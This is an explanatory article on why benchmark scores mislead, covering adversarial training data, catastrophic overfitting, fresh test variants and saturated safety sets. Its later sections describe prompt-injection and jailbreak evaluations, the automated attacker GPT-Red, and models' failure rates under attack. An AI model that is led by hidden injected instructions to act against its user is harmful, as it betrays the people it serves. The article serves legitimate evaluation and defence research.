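Training on the failures raised the score on similar failures from 7.3% to 49.5%. Training on ordinary new questions, written without a model, produced most of the same gain, perhaps because all the new questions shared a format. Training on the failures helped more on earlier adversarial sets, but it lowered the average score on the outside sets by more than four points, while training on the ordinary questions raised it by one. The score on questions like the existing ones hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss.

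RoBERTa was already strong on the outside sets. BERT was weaker, and all three kinds of new question helped it, but in the same order. Adding the failures raised its average from 20% to 29%, adding the random sample raised it to 34%, and adding the ordinary questions raised it to 35%. When trained on new questions alone, BERT scored significantly higher with the ordinary ones than with the adversarial ones on nine of the 12 outside sets, and more than ten points higher on six. DROP, a reading test whose makers had also collected questions adversarially, was an exception across models.

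Models trained on the random sample did better on most of the outside sets than models trained only on the failures. If a team building a targeted fix makes 1,000 attempts to fool its model and trains on only the 125 that succeed, it discards the attempts that keep the training data close to normal use. Kaushik and colleagues found that the writers had avoided subjects BERT handled well. Among the validation questions that fooled it, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in a matched set from writers who worked without a model. Bowman and Dahl had worried about this kind of gap in adversarial test sets, and in this study it appeared in the training data.

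### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds of collecting items and retraining. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports an experiment with twenty rounds. To make that feasible, the researchers used only ten passages, from scientific, historical, biographical and narrative texts. Three groups of writers produced statements that either follow from a passage or don't. One group saw no model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed checks by other people.

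The main test had nearly 1,000 statements that researchers wrote about the same ten passages without a model in the loop. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was still ahead. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies a score of about 79% for that model. The difference was significant (McNemar's test, p < 0.01). People scored 93.2%.

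The benefit also carried over to ALBERT, a model that was not used to collect the statements. It scored 85.8% after training on statements written against the updated model and 83.1% after training on ordinary ones. This gain was about half the original model's.

Kaushik and colleagues had found that adversarial data made models worse on most outside tests. The twenty-round study attributes the difference to the number of rounds, because one round covers only a few of a model's weaknesses while many rounds force writers to keep finding new ones. Some of its measurements support this. Writers fooled the unchanged model at a fairly constant rate, but the updated one less and less often. Their statements against the updated model became more complex from round to round and resembled one another less than those in the other groups.

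However, the number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation. Writers who faced the unchanged model in effect had one very long round, and their statements also produced a better model than ordinary statements did (p < 0.05). Updating the model produced a further significant gain. The amount of data per passage probably matters too. Each of the ten passages had about 700 statements, enough to cover many of the ways a model could misread the passage, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage in the set that fooled BERT.

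The two studies differ even more in how far the test data was from the training data. The twenty-round study used the same passages for both, while the 12 outside sets in the other study came from different sources and had different kinds of questions. On HANS and on the part of MNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text, all the models from the twenty-round study, including the one from before the first round, did about equally well. Twenty rounds of adversarial statements therefore improved the model on its ten passages but gave no measurable benefit on these two tests. On data this different from the training data, the two studies disagree only about whether adversarial data does harm.

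Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each. The higher price can still be worthwhile for a developer who cares about a narrow domain and can keep collecting them, such as the shop with its few pages of return rules, but there is less reason to pay it for a fix meant to hold across all uses.

### Resisting only one kind of attack

Image classifiers provide an older and more extreme example. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. In adversarial training, developers create such altered images throughout training and teach the model to label them correctly. A fast method estimates the most harmful change in one step, while a stronger method refines it over many steps and takes much longer.

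In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They tested every model on ordinary images and against a strong 50-step attack.

| Method used in training | Ordinary images | Images altered by the strong attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
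| The same, with a step 1.25 times as long | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| The same, with a step twice as long | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Several steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Both models that scored 0.00% did well on ordinary images and resisted the one-step attack they had trained on, a pattern that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the model overfits to the weaker, one-step attack rather than to its training images. Its accuracy against that attack jumps even on new images, just as its accuracy against the stronger attack collapses. Only a different attack, not new test images, would therefore have exposed the problem.

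Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a lack of variety. A single step from the unaltered image changes each pixel value by the maximum amount or not at all, so the model never sees smaller changes. Random starting points add them. With one of the bad settings, they also recovered 38.86% accuracy by testing the model on a small batch of training images under the stronger attack and stopping training once accuracy on that batch collapsed.

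*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail. Pan saved a model every 100 training batches. Between two of those points, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the one-step and ten-step changes fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 is a perfect match. The training attack had become harmless, and the model was in effect learning from ordinary images.

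Pan followed the path from a robust version of the model to the collapsed one and found that the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the loss therefore did almost nothing to return the model to the robust version. A weak check was also misleading, because accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

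The comparison with language models is limited because adversarial training keeps creating new altered images for the current model, while a developer who trains on 200 return questions reuses the same ones. The shop's assistant is therefore unlikely to fail through this exact mechanism. In both cases, though, training and testing use the same kind of challenge, so a model can score almost perfectly and still have no resistance to a slightly different one.

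### When a targeted fix carries over

A fix is more likely to carry over if its examples vary in the feature that matters. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help with this. For HANS, the variety came from including passive sentences that support the statement as well as ones that don't, and for the classifiers it came from random starting points. The shop would need questions about many exceptions, including plenty where the customer is in time and the assistant should grant the refund.

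More rounds help if each one brings in types of failure that the previous ones missed. In the twenty-round study, ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, so a team that can run only one or two rounds may do better to collect ordinary questions. A gain on items close to the fix is weak evidence of a gain on distant ones. McCoy and colleagues found a large gain on short sentences about comparisons and a small one on long sentences, even though both tested the same shortcut.

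Ordinary scores did not reliably reveal problems in these experiments. They fell after training on the numerical reasoning set, but they held steady or rose when BERT still failed most passive sentences after the smaller fixes, when RoBERTa got worse on the outside sets, and when the classifiers lost all resistance to the strong attack. A developer needs separate scores for types of failure that the fix left out and for cases where the model's old habit gave the right answer. In the shop example, the 800 return questions that version 1 answered correctly would serve as those cases.

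To estimate how well a final version, trained on everything, would handle an exception that nobody has thought of yet, the shop could sort its 200 failures by the exception involved, such as sale goods, opened packages or personalised items. It would then train one trial version for each type, with that type left out, and test each version on the type it had not seen, as McCoy and colleagues did with withheld patterns. The average over the trials is the estimate. The baseline is again a second run of version 1.

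Withholding only one or two patterns would not be enough. BERT's scores on the 15 withheld patterns where the shortcut fails ranged from 0% to 100%, so a trial that withheld only one could have made the same fix look perfect or useless.

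## Freshly written tests as a check on a high score

Leaving one type of failure out of training at a time takes many training runs, and only the developer can do it. As an easier check that needs no retraining, evaluators can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, run the model on both sets and compare the scores. The scores should be about equal if the model has learned the skill, and lower on the new questions if it has learned only the old ones.

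### Measuring the drop

The fresh-variant gap is the old score minus the score on the fresh variants:

G = s_old − s_new

The two sets contain different items, so the random errors of both scores contribute to the standard error of the gap:

SE(G) = √( s_old(1 − s_old)/n_old + s_new(1 − s_new)/n_new )

Suppose the shop corrects its two wrong answer keys, and its next assistant passes 196 of the 200 old questions (98%) but only 166 of 200 fresh variants (83%). The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of √(0.000098 + 0.000706), or 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 21 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. If the fresh score were 95%, the gap would be 3 points with a standard error of 1.8, which could easily be chance.

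Nearly 90% of the uncertainty in the first example comes from the fresh set, because scores near 98%, like the old set's, vary little. Another 200 fresh questions would cut the standard error to 2.1 points, while adding old questions would hardly change it. The formula, like the paired test, assumes that items are independent.

The meaning of the 83% depends on how the shop chose the fresh questions. The old 200 were questions that version 1 had failed. If the shop writes 200 new questions about exceptions and keeps them all, version 1 would pass about 80% of them, and 83% would be almost no improvement. If the shop writes 1,000 and keeps only the 200 or so that version 1 fails, version 1 would pass about 20% of those on a second run, and 83% would be a large improvement. The shop should apply the original filter to the fresh questions and run version 1 on them as well.

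### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) applied this check to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image tests. Researchers had competed on them for almost ten years, tuning their models on the same test images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by the original recipes, taking images from the same sources and giving the people who checked the labels the original instructions. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

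| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images. To find out why, the researchers split the drop into three parts. With p_old for a model's true accuracy on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones, and p_new for its true accuracy on images like the new ones, the split is

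s_old − s_new = (s_old − p_old) + (p_old − p_new) + (p_new − s_new)

The first part is the adaptivity gap, which is how much adapting models to the old test set inflated their scores on it. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is random error in the new sample, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images.

Separating the first two parts requires scores from many models. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should lose more accuracy on the new images, because their developers had more chances to adapt them to the old ones. Recht and colleagues found that later models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model with 90% on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 98% would get about 93%. The ranking of the models hardly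 changed. A harder test would produce this pattern, and the researchers concluded that the new images were harder.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" shows how much the choice of images can change scores on a new test. The researchers measured how often the people checking the labels selected an image as an example of its class, and built three new test sets with different average selection rates. All the labels were correct. Compared with their scores on the original images, models scored about two points higher on the set with an average rate of 0.93, about three points lower on the set with a rate of 0.85, and almost 12 points lower on the set with a rate of 0.73. The main results use the third set because its rate is closest to the original images' rate of 0.71.

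Even that match was imperfect, because the researchers estimated each rate from as few as ten people. If nine out of ten selected an image, a larger group might have selected it less often. Images chosen for a high estimate therefore have, on average, a slightly lower true rate than estimated, which is regression to the mean again. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

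### Choosing among models by the same test

The adaptivity gap can arise without any copying. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its assistant, each of which would pass 95% of such questions in the long run, and keeps the one with the best score on its 200 questions. If luck affects each version's score independently, the chosen version will score about 97.6% on average, although it is no better than the rest. This effect, called adaptive overfitting, would add only about 0.4 points on a test with 10,000 questions.

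In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that repeatedly consulting the same held-out data can make a classifier seem to work when it doesn't. The labels in their data were random, so no classifier could do better than chance.

Competitions have the same problem, because teams can submit repeatedly and learn from each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed an algorithm that limits what they learn by announcing a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses what happens when one participant opens many accounts. In that analysis, the number of test items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

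Recht and colleagues offer two reasons why they found so little adaptive overfitting. Researchers may have followed something like the Ladder without planning to, since they mostly build on methods that clearly beat the previous best. The models may also have been too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Developers trained nearly all of them in the same way on the same images, and many made the same errors on CIFAR-10. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations or rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

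Neither protection helps much when developers train on a small adversarial subset. ImageNet researchers tuned their designs on the test images but trained on separate ones, whereas the shop's developers read every failure and can change the assistant until it passes that question. Recht and colleagues describe training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. With only 200 questions, luck also has more influence on which version scores highest. The fresh variants lose their value in the same way if the shop changes the assistant in response to their failures, and it then has to write new ones.

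### Are the fresh questions simply harder?

After the ImageNet result, anyone who reports a drop has to show that the fresh items are no harder than the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took particular care over this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They suspected that models had seen GSM8K's school mathematics problems during training, and commissioned a new set, GSM1k.

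People wrote every problem without help from a language model. The researchers told them how many steps each solution should take, so the new set would match the old one. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, so the researchers dropped some problems until the answer sizes matched, which left 1,205.

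They also checked the difficulty with people and with older models. Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set seemed no harder. But with so few people, the average is uncertain by several tenths of a problem, which could hide a modest difference in difficulty.

For the other check, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which did about equally well on the two sets. This is the most direct control, because the models' training data predated GSM8K and so could not have included the old problems. But it is weaker than it looks, because both models are poor at mathematics, and the score of a model that solves few problems has little room to fall. Version 1 would be a better control for the shop's fresh questions, because it passes most exception questions and nobody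 has trained it on the 200.

In tests between April and July 2024, the largest drops were about 8%. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it, but that probability explained only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

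A model that has memorised some test items may still have the skill. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the skill even if it has seen the test. An evaluator who finds that a subset has leaked therefore still needs a score on newly written items to know whether the weakness is gone.

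Human baselines also can't show that a model memorised the old test. Recht and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models as on the original ones. The new images were harder only for the models, which is a real weakness, but models could have it without having memorised the original images.

### Changing the numbers or the conditions

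Evaluators can produce fresh items faster by altering old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

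Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found no significant change in score for 21 of 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. When they compared groups of models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the 100 original questions and 82.1% on 5,000 new versions, a gap of 5.9 points. The gap is not statistically significant because its standard error is 3.3 points. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 100 originals, so generating more new versions would barely reduce it.

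The new questions were also harder. In one example, the original question had 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with ranges that included the original values. That difference is close to the model's whole measured drop, though it comes from a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions, but they do not think extensive testing adds much to their main point.

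Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and analysed the answers question by question. Their method accounts for the template each variant shares with an original question, which makes it more sensitive than comparing total scores. They found a significant change for eight models, including Phi-3.5-mini, before any correction for testing 20 at once. They also showed that the new questions contained larger numbers overall, and after they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

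For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared whenever Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. For Phi-2, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with large numbers. Only two models showed an effect for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters and none of the newer ones, so their results correct the record on the 2024 models but do not describe current ones.

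Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method the same, so in *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also changed the method. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and had experts write two variants of each. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard one looks almost identical to the original but needs a different and more difficult method.

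| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Two models that were among the best in early 2025 did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so they had learned more than the exact questions. Both lost about 15 points on the hard variants, partly because these were designed to be harder. Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors on problems whose easier versions the model could solve. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, mostly cases where the model applied a familiar method or assumption that no longer held. One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table sit next to each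 other. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the previous speaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those 10 it treated the problem as the original one.

Their results also include a clear case of memorised items. Some of the original problems came from the public training set of MATH and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model for mathematics, solved 32% of the originals from the training set and 5% of those from the test set. On simple variants with changed numbers, it solved 7% and 8% respectively, so the advantage on training problems disappeared.

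Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed a stricter way to score small changes in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one item, some of which can have a different correct answer. A model passes the set only if it gets every item right. If it passes each of four items 95% of the time, independently, it passes the set only 81% of the time. Contrast sets therefore leave room to measure improvement after scores on single items have saturated.

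Freshly written tests also expose shortcuts. If sale shoes can be returned within 14 days, the shop could write two questions about the same shoes, one about a return after 13 days and another about a return after 15. An assistant that refuses every return would get the first question wrong in every such test, despite scoring 90% on the original subset.

### Questions newer than the training data

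A model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. LiveBench, which White and colleagues maintain, relies on this. *LiveBench* (2024) describes questions drawn from recent mathematics competitions, papers, news articles and datasets, along with harder versions of older tests. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), the organisers replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so a full refresh takes about six months. If they publish new questions immediately, a model whose training data end three months before the test could have seen about half of them. An evaluator who wants a score unaffected by memorisation has to separate the questions by date.

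*LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a similar approach for programming, using a test that keeps adding new problems. The paper uses the test to look for contamination and reports signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval, an older programming test. Because the problems are dated, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on those from before and after the end of its training data. OpenAI also relied on dates in 2026, when it built a security test from recently discovered software vulnerabilities.

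A drop after the cutoff date can also mean that recent problems are harder. A model whose training data end later can serve as a control because it could have seen both groups. If it also does worse on the later problems, difficulty is the likely cause. A benchmark with recent questions can still become uninformative. LiveBench, for example, has a very high saturation index. Replacing items also breaks the comparison with past scores unless the evaluator runs the older models on the new questions.

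### Standard and adversarial safety scores in January 2026

Safety tests have the same problem as skill tests, because a model may refuse the harmful requests in a well-known set but comply with others. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for models on standard safety benchmarks and on established jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the results for text, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

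| Model | Standard benchmarks | Adversarial evaluation | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 20.2 |

These drops are much larger than those on GSM1k or ImageNet, but they are not gaps between a benchmark and a freshly written version of it. The low scores show that a high score on the standard benchmarks was a poor guide to behaviour under attack. They are not evidence that the models had memorised those benchmarks, because the researchers did not match the two kinds of test for difficulty, and attacks become established because they worked on earlier models. The ranking also changed, with Grok 4.1 Fast last on the standard tests and second on the adversarial ones. This result needs caution, because the report's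 own text describes Grok as last or nearly last on every measure.

The pattern was less uniform for requests that combined text and images. GPT-5.2 scored higher under adversarial evaluation (97.2%) than on the standard benchmarks (92.1%), and Grok 4.1 Fast's score barely changed, although the abstract reports that all models got substantially worse. Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro lost only four and seven points, respectively. GPT-5.2's text scores would thus have been a misleading guide to how well it handles images, and a developer would need a separate adversarial test for each kind of input.

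## What developers report about their own saturated safety sets

Outside researchers ran the January 2026 safety comparison. Developers run many more safety tests on their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards are especially useful because the company retired several of its test sets between August 2025 and September 2026 and gave its reasons. The scores are self-reported, and most of the test items are private.

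### From the standard set to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's standard set for disallowed content consists of requests that company policy forbids, such as requests for hateful text or criminal advice. An automatic grader checks whether each answer is safe. By August 2025, recent models scored almost perfectly on it. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the set was relatively saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes, and that the company planned to stop publishing it. The remaining differences looked like chance. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, o3, on one category of personal data and slightly higher on another, and neither difference was significant.

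OpenAI had already tried a harder set, a "challenging" refusal evaluation included in its system cards for the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-4o gave safe answers to about 71% of those prompts and o1 to 92%, although both scored at least 99% on the standard set. Moving to a reasoning model had thus removed most of the failures on the harder set too.

OpenAI introduced the replacement set, Production Benchmarks, in 2025. It contains multi-turn conversations modelled on real use of its products, and the company later said it had built the set around cases its existing models did not handle well. At first the set showed both improvements and regressions between models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5's fast version did significantly better than GPT-4o on two categories of illicit requests and significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. The pass rate does not measure severity,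 but OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity.

### Are Production Benchmarks flattening?

The cards report the following comparisons on Production Benchmarks.

| Date of card | New model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | o3 | Generally equal or better |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | Significant changes in both directions |
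| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | About equal |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 series | Earlier reasoning models | Similar, except on gore |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | No significant difference, except on gore and sexual content |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Equal or better |

The April result is commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *GPT 5.5*, which also notes that not all categories were saturated. The July, August and September results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the update in its *GPT-5.6* (2026), and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In July and August, OpenAI followed the exceptions with a description of extra safeguards for such content, which suggests that the new models did worse there.

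Three cards in a row, from April to August, found little or no improvement. This suggests that scores are flattening, but it isn't enough to call the set saturated. Equal scores well below the ceiling would be stagnation, or the models may really have been about equally safe. The set may also be too small to show modest gains. If a category's true score rose from 80% to 85%, an unpaired test would need about 900 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The set can still detect regressions, as the results on gore indicate.

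The published scores from GPT-5 to Astra do not form a single comparable series, because the test changed along the way. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories and renamed the violence category "gore". In August it tested its models at their lowest reasoning settings, to match how most people use ChatGPT. By September the main measure had changed from the share of answers that were not unsafe to a safe completion rate, which also covers the model's actions. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly. Even the scores it repeats for older models may come from later versions of those models.

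Comparisons within one card avoid most of these problems, but the choice of items can still favour the new model. OpenAI describes the reference models only as its "existing models". If some items were chosen because the predecessor failed them, part of any improvement over it would be regression to the mean.

OpenAI has not retired every set on which its models stopped improving. Mowshowitz described the tests of harmful requests that combine text and images as still saturated in April 2026, and the company kept reporting them. In July it found only minor, non-significant declines, and in September it found a general improvement, with a non-significant decline on hate. Such a set can still be used to check for regressions, although the system cards do not present it that way.

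### How the prompt-injection tests ran out

A prompt injection is an instruction an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. OpenAI tested its models on known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email. It also built a set of stronger attacks in largely the same format, aimed at web search and the model's use of software tools. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted, and the last column is the difference between the two sets.

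| Model | Known attacks on connectors | Stronger attacks on search and tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not given | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% | 10.2 |

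Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the known attacks fell from 35.1% to 2.9%, a twelvefold drop, while failures on the stronger attacks fell only by a quarter, from 57.7% to 43.2%. An evaluator who had seen only the results on the known attacks would have thought the weakness nearly gone. The 40-point gap between GPT-5.2's two failure rates shows that resistance to the known attacks was a poor guide to resistance to stronger ones. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had memorised the known attacks, because although the two sets work somewhat like an old test and its fresh variants, OpenAI made the new attacks harder on purpose.

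The connector set stopped being able to show improvement well before the company dropped it. If each attempt counts as a pass or a fail and every model faced the same number, scores of 99.8% and 99.9% are both possible only with at least 800 attempts. GPT-5.4 would have failed two of 800, and fewer than six unless the set had at least 2,400 attempts. The paired test requires six fixes, so in all likelihood no successor to GPT-5.4 could have shown a gain.

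By the rule of three, a perfect score on 800 fresh attempts would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but only for known attacks like these.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped both sets because recent models had saturated them. That fits the connector scores, but the July scores on the stronger attacks, where Sol failed 9.0% and Terra 5.4%, don't meet the definition of saturation used here. If that set also had 800 attempts, Sol failed 72 and Terra 43, and the paired test would give a p-value below 0.01 even if they had no failures in common. The set could still be used to distinguish models in July, so either Astra saturated it or OpenAI applied a looser standard.

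### HealthBench and a ceiling far below 100

OpenAI gave a different reason for moving away from HealthBench, a public test in which graders score medical answers against lists of criteria. The company believed the test, then just over a year old, was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, a level above which score differences mostly reflect noise. It recommended HealthBench Professional, a test focused on clinicians' use, instead. OpenAI and the later Astra card give these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the answers. HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult items.

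| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

From GPT-5 to Astra, scores rose by 0.6 points on HealthBench and 18.5 on Professional. OpenAI adds that gains on Professional have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on HealthBench have. This is a good reason to prefer Professional, because it concerns what the scores predict as well as how high they are. But it doesn't establish whether HealthBench is saturated, with a ceiling of about 58, or stagnant, with a much higher one.

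The length adjustment makes this harder to judge. Long answers can satisfy more criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, scored 64.2 before the adjustment and 50.9 after it. Astra scored 56.9 before and 58.3 after. The adjustment is reasonable, but it turns GPT-5.1's 7.3-point lead into a 7.4-point deficit. GPT-5.1's raw score of 64.2 also shows that the grading criteria allow scores above 58.

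Another variant, HealthBench Consensus, is more clearly saturated, with GPT-5.5 scoring 95.6 and Sol and Astra both scoring 95.5. The main test still separates weaker models. In August OpenAI reported scores on it of 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 55.0 for the updated Sol, both at low reasoning settings.

### An automated attacker

After using fixed lists of attacks, OpenAI turned to attackers that change. It trained a model called GPT-Red to find new prompt injections through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other. OpenAI added GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August 2026. One month later, it reported that 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, failed against Astra, up from 96.23%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and OpenAI called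 that test saturated as well.

This is surprisingly fast, because an attacker that keeps learning should be harder to exhaust than a fixed list. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training. The image classifiers resisted only the attack they had trained on, which is a reason to test with a different attacker as well.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from its own contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, with Astra's safeguards on. These figures look much worse than GPT-Red's partly because they count 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99.79% of single attempts would still fail at least once in 15 about 3% of the time.

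Under the same assumption, Gray Swan's results imply success rates of about 2.1% per attempt against Sol and 0.6% against Astra, a fall by a factor of 3.5. Against GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Astra was also more resistant to attacks from elsewhere, but the improvement was much smaller. The calculation is rough, because some scenarios are surely easier to attack than others, and the two tests cover different situations.

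### Scoring the worst of many attempts

Single jailbreak attempts had also become too easy for models to resist. In August 2025 OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests, and GPT-5's reasoning version answered safely 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 98.5% to 99.5% for o3.

The tests that followed let an attacker hold a conversation, read the answers and change strategy. OpenAI also scores the model by its worst result over n attempts, so the model succeeds only if it never gives unsafe help. If it resists each attempt independently with probability q, it succeeds with probability qⁿ.

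| Chance of resisting one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

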